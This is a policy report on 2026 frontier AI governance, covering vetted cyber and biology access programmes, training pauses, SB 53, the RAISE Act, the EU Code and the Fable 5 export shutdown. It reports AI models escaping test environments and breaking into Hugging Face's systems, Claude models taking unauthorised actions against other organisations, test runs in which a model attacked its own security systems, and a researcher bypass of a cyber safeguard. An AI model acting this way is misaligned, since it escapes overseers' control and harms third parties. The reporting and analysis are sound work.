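An individual must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration number and attest to security controls such as multi-factor authentication. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs outside evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can apply if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can provide a redacted client report or similar proof. The US government helps Anthropic review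 every new applicant for Specialized Access.

Some safeguards remain after vetting. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level, and its classifiers still block some permitted work by mistake. Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, although some organisations with existing exemptions can avoid this. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Security firms need separate approval before using the model for clients.

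OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. It soon began expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained further for defensive work, which refused fewer legitimate requests. It could also analyse a compiled program without the source code, which helps with malware. In June, OpenAI let approved security companies build GPT-5.5 into what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

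Google has also limited models to selected users, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and the first release of Gemini 4 Argon.

Verification can establish who is asking for an exploit, which a misuse classifier can't do because the exploit looks the same whoever asks for it. But a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee, or an attacker can steal its account. So Anthropic also limits the number of users and is phasing out long-lived access keys, which a thief could use for months.

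### Trusted access for the life sciences

Access for biologists has opened more slowly. In August, Anthropic still limited them to Opus-class models for professional work. It was developing a programme with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants. The programme was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy. By November, researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The model has fewer biological restrictions than Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's 30-day data retention still applies by default. OpenAI has launched a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, according to a headline listed with surprisetalk's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*.

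The slower pace makes sense because a mistake could do more harm in biology. Early access also takes longer to improve defenses there. Security partners can use Mythos to fix the flaws that an attacker would exploit, but biologists have no equally quick way to protect people from a disease. They might use a model to develop a vaccine or a better way of detecting outbreaks, which would take far longer than a few months. Trusted access in biology is therefore mainly a way to let legitimate research continue while safeguards remain in place, possibly for years.

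### OpenAI's case for wider access

Three weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI argued against restricting such models to a small group of approved partners. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt. OpenAI called this "democratizing cyber defense", but planned to keep safeguards and oversight in place.

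By September, OpenAI was restricting a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in much the same way. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached the Critical threshold for cyber security in its Preparedness Framework. A small group of testers got access to its full hacking abilities first. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI planned to widen defensive access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It conceded that the limits would prevent some legitimate work on vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The two companies now differ less in principle than OpenAI's argument in April suggested.

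OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals for cyber defenders published on October 21, describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period when AI can help defenders more than attackers. To use this window, OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants investment to fix old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. This plan fits the patching record better than one based only on access, since underfunded maintenance is a large part of why so many known flaws remain unpatched. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits for its Daybreak cyber programme, but the credits pay for the use of OpenAI's models, so they help maintainers who lack a good tool more than those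 who lack time.

### The delays Anthropic disclosed in November

In an essay on November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, give the same account. The essay disclosed other delays too, and some news reports confused them. Johnson reported that Anthropic was postponing the public release of its latest model by six weeks, but that figure applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet built.

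Anthropic delayed the model mainly to protect its weights better against theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if this work had not gone far enough by January.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve their misuse classifiers. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei does not name the models or give the length of the pause. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 earlier in November, so the pause did not stop every launch that autumn. Separately, Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

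Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors.

Weak classifiers become a problem once customers can use a model, so a company can finish training and improve them before launch. Weak security is a problem as soon as the weights exist, because a thief could copy them and run the model without any classifiers. A company that doubts its security therefore has a reason to delay pretraining, not just release.

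The pretraining delay is hard to check from outside. A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if Anthropic let them publish whether its training schedule had changed. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although share prices can move for many reasons on any given day.

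### Similar delays in the summer

Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some training that summer after their models behaved dangerously in tests. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Forlini.

OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In early August it had also announced that it would slow Astra's release because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Astra went to a limited set of organisations on September 3, about four weeks after that announcement, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it within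 days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI used the delay to change both the model and its surroundings. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also designed a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The tests concern the failure that caused the delay, but they are OpenAI's own, and a model that has learned to pass one may still misbehave in an unfamiliar situation.

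In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents it had reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams could return to their old jobs only after meeting security criteria.

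Those criteria are a better basis for a pause than a fixed number of weeks, which a company can wait out without solving the problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's pause, arguing that laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because someone makes them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, expects how long such pauses last to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

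### Who gets left out

Restricted access gives a few companies power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A large bank can lobby more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

Limits on access can hinder defenders, as they did Hugging Face during the July break-in. The company tried to use Anthropic's models to fight back, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Anthropic's safeguards did nothing to stop the attack, which came from another developer's test.

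Anthropic has responded by giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 and receive suggested patches, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. The scanning service suits routine patching, but it would not have helped Hugging Face much, because a company under attack needs to ask the model its own questions.

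The Cyber Verification Program now covers that kind of work and accepts individuals, but it did not offer Mythos-class models until October 6. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month. Some small defenders therefore had to wait for Mythos while attackers could already download a model with similar skills, and a head start backfires in that situation.

Defenders outside the United States face further obstacles. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons it may turn an organisation down, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible because a government could order a local company to hand over its account. But a foreign power company that wants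 Specialized Access depends partly on the US government's opinion of it. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

### Advertising, secrecy and computing power

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing details. He is right that a company benefits when it calls its own product too dangerous to sell. But the evidence for the model's abilities includes the UK AI Security Institute's network test and Mozilla's Firefox fixes as well as Anthropic's own claims. His complaint about patching has held up better, since most of the reported open-source flaws were still unpatched in November.

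Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint that anyone can compare with the full report once it appears. The hashes can show that Anthropic did not rewrite a finding afterwards, but not how serious the unpublished findings are or how the company chose its partners. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that three totals fell in November because the company stopped counting many reported findings that had turned out to be duplicates.

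Anthropic may also have limited Mythos Preview because it was short of computing power. After the free credits, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40 in November. The high price may mean the model was expensive to run, though companies also charge more when they have no competition. A shortage does not explain the later restrictions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic saves little or no computing power by giving the public the version that blocks hacking requests.

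## What do governments demand of developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of their 2026 delays and access limits themselves. California and the European Union already have laws on frontier models, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three governments expect large developers to write a safety framework and follow it. None requires a regulator to judge a model safe before release, though the EU can order a company to take a dangerous model off the market afterwards.

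| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same developers, for models they develop, deploy or operate in New York | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models offered in the EU |
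| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | A developer must file a disclosure statement, whatever the model's risk | Regulators can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

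### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), puts most duties on large developers. Each must publish and comply with a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

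When developers release a model, they must publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving a model to a few selected users also counts as a release, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Project Glasswing's partners put the model to practical use, so a restricted launch of this kind appears to carry the same duties as a public one. Developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

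SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

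Because of that last phrase, the definition may not cover the risk of a criminal personally directing a model through an attack on a power grid, as the criminal is arguably supervising the model. Yet such attacks are much of what Anthropic and OpenAI feared when they restricted their best hacking models.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. The law relies more on exposing problems than on fines. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a danger to the authorities. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

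### New York's RAISE Act

National Law Review reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, moved the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws define catastrophic risk the same way, including the gap for attacks that a person directs.

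The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. A developer needs the agreement of a new state office to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California it can choose another reasonable schedule itself. The New York office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, so the law could become more demanding without a new vote.

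From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that stem from the models' high capabilities. The Act does not prescribe a method, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it meets its obligations, according to TechInformed. More than 25 companies had signed by the time of that report, including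 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, this chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

The central rule is that a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, reassess the model, and restrict, withhold or withdraw it as necessary. Four risks always require an assessment: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail.

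The company therefore still sets its own limits, as in its voluntary policy, but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. The Code also covers more cyber misuse than the American laws. Its definition includes making large attacks easier for people to carry out, so it still covers the risk when an attacker supervises the model.

A company must send the AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time it releases the model, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends a shorter one without delay. Either way, officials may have no time to study the evidence before the release.

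Under the Code, the report must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether governments or other outsiders influenced the decision. A signatory that limited a model at the White House's request, as OpenAI did in June, would be expected to disclose that influence to Brussels in its report on the model, unless American national security law prevented it.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and require more safeguards, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can also fine a company or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of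 €1.5 billion.

The European Commission has an option between talking to an AI provider and punishing it. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU already settles some competition cases this way.

### Can a developer cite a less careful rival?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't set a minimum level of safeguards. A developer could put a competitor clause in its framework and lower its safeguards when the clause allows it, without violating the framework. It could also rewrite the framework after a rival's release. Under either law, it would have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, but neither law sets a standard for the justification. A company could remove a promise to pause, as Anthropic did from its policy in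 February, and satisfy this rule by explaining why.

Quietly ignoring the framework would be illegal, which is an improvement over voluntary policies. But vague wording about rivals, like Google DeepMind's, would still be hard to enforce.

Both laws exclude from catastrophic risk any risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, provided the information comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore claim the exclusion by citing a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not by citing a rival's chatbot. This resembles the fixed baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their capability thresholds. The exclusion determines which risks a company has to address, but the company still decides how strong its safeguards are. The exclusion also covers only information, so it is less relevant to a model that carries out an attack itself.

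New York also preserves a developer's right to argue after an incident that someone else was responsible, possibly a rival whose model the attacker also used. But the provision concerns blame for past harm and does not permit a developer to weaken its safeguards.

The EU Code is harder to reconcile with a competitor clause. A signatory has to conclude that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a rival's dangerous release does not make those risks smaller. Since companies write their own criteria, one might still try to define acceptable risk relative to what is already available, but it would have to defend that definition to the AI Office.

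The Code allows some comparisons with existing models. A company can skip certain duties, such as publishing a summary of its report, if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". To qualify, the reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable, and the company must know a lot about the model's design and safeguards. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks. These conditions rule out a rival's unguarded model and make the exemption useful mainly for comparisons with a company's own older models.

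A rival's release most clearly relaxes the requirement to protect a model from theft. The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free download. Some mid-range models may have qualified for this exemption after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the leading closed models are still more capable. The Code doesn't explain how to treat a model that is weaker overall but stronger in biology, where an exemption could be dangerous. A developer whose model is exempt still needs safeguards against misuse.

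Rivals can also make the Code stricter. Signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond common best practice. If one company shows that a better classifier is practical, the others may find it harder to justify a worse one. If the AI Office holds signatories to this standard, it would give some legal force to the race to the top that Amodei describes.

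### OpenAI's separate legal framework

Companies can meet their legal duties in a separate document from their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI maintains it alongside the older Preparedness Framework, which contains the four conditions for lowering safeguards after a rival's release.

The legal framework overlaps heavily with the Preparedness Framework. Its middle and top tiers for biology and hacking closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. But the legal framework starts from a much lower level of harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers manipulation, although OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory.

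The legal framework has no clause allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards because of a rival. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. So if OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework because of a rival, it would still have to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable under the legal framework. That is some protection, but OpenAI decides through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, so an outsider would struggle to prove the decision wrong.

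SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. California probably could not fine OpenAI just for breaking a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, though it might have a case if OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Keeping the two documents separate lets a company aim higher in its voluntary policy without risking a lawsuit each time it falls short, but it also makes the promises that go beyond the law the hardest to enforce.

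### Voluntary agreements with the White House

The US federal government has no comparable law. In 2026 it relied on voluntary agreements and an executive order on AI testing, and in June it used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before public release. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The result was a voluntary framework for government review (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

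The White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Secrecy can be justified for some tests, since a published list of dangerous requests would help attackers and let developers train for the test. But a smaller developer cannot prepare for standards it has never seen, and the public cannot judge whether officials treat all companies alike. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to publish their methods.

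On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Frontier developers are supposed to have four layers of control:

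1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

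The provision on hacking followed a series of incidents, including four in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Outside auditing goes beyond California's SB 53, which requires a company only to describe how it uses outsiders. But an auditor who checks whether controls work as intended can approve a company whose controls are designed to do very little.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord could still matter legally, because if a signatory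 falsely claimed to have these controls, California might treat the claim as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

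| Proposal | Status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

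The MONITOR Act would change release decisions most directly, because a developer could not release a model based only on its own assessment. The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of how companies build models, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for rivals to release several new generations of models.

### When a government wants fewer limits

Governments also press developers to loosen their own rules. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term for a supplier whose products could endanger the systems that depend on them.

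This dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, whereas most of the laws above address the risk that criminals misuse a model or that it escapes control. Rivals weaken this kind of restraint too, and here the buyer can openly invite them to compete.

State law would give a company little support in such a dispute. Both California and New York exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that wants to keep its own limits on military use has to rely on its contracts, the courts and public opinion. Losing government work could easily cost it more than a fine in either state.

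Although one part of the government found Anthropic too restrictive, others still needed the company and kept working with it after the label. Amodei signed the White House accord seven months later, and by October federal officials were helping Anthropic review applicants for its most sensitive cyber programme.

### What is known about compliance

There is little public evidence on whether developers obey these laws, partly because some of what they tell regulators stays private. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests. It will publish anonymised summaries of incidents every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. The EU has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers since August 2025, and it plans to continue them before using its formal powers. These private talks may fix problems faster than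 a lawsuit would, but they give outsiders little evidence to examine.

Ziosi and colleagues, in their November study for the Carnegie Endowment, think the main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify the claims. They think California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also want it to settle early which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These connections bring expertise, but they also mean the study is not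 an outside view of the industry or the government.

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models suggests that the concern about incident reports is justified. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the break-in to California. Under the EU Code, companies are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

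If a law requires developers to report only disasters, officials will learn little from near misses. Lowering California's reporting threshold would mean some extra paperwork for developers but give officials much earlier warning.

### Developers abroad

The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. SB 53 has no exception for foreign developers either. On paper, a Chinese company therefore faces the same rules as an American one.

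The thresholds exempt some capable developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a framework in California or New York, however dangerous its model is. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under either law. Distillation and more efficient training can bring a model close to the frontier with less computing power, so the rules may miss some of the rivals that worry American developers most. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need more legislation.

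TechInformed noted that the Code's early signatories included no Chinese companies. Chinese companies must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets there. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would mainly affect law-abiding European businesses.

These laws therefore can't remove the problem of less careful rivals, but they can prevent the companies they cover from responding to those rivals in secret, and the EU can stop some of these companies from weakening their safeguards. Compliance puts an American developer at little disadvantage against its largest domestic competitors, because they face most of the same duties. A foreign rival that publishes its weights, however, can ignore all three laws with much less to lose.

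## Why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline, and how did it return?

In June 2026, no American law on frontier models let federal officials stop a release. When the Trump administration objected to Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department instead used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past one of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before giving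 either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the licence was necessary. The rule also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. That evening Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, though older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

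On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

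OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also had a restricted start. The table shows who outside the two companies could use each model.

| From | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Nobody | Over 100 approved US organisations | A small group of partners |
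| July 1 | The public | Approved organisations | A small group of partners |
| July 9 | The public | Approved organisations | The public |

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to many people in American offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

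Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. If an American firm's coding tool passes on a question from a Canadian employee, Anthropic may see only the firm's account. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made clear how disruptive the order was. The June 26 letter avoided the problem of identifying foreign users by clearing whole organisations along with their foreign staff.

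Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some basis in fact, but calls its use against all foreigners unprecedented.

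Treating the use of a model as an export was also new, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible counterargument, that access amounts to handing over the technology because a rival can distil a model from its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from one.

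On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was legal.

### What the Amazon researchers found

By Anthropic's account, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company did not acknowledge the exploit code until June 30. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a few minor flaws that were already known. At that point the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company was relying on a report that it believed was behind the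 order.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the research paper at Anthropic's request. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the code in the experiment contained publicly known flaws and others that the researchers had planted. She considered what Fable 5 did to be ordinary defensive work. Press reports at the time suggested that the bypass unlocked the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software, which would be more serious. Her account is the best outside evidence about the paper, although Anthropic chose her to read it.

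It is less certain how the finding reached the government. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, about a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, according to S&P Global (2026). He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said that CAISI makes such assessments.

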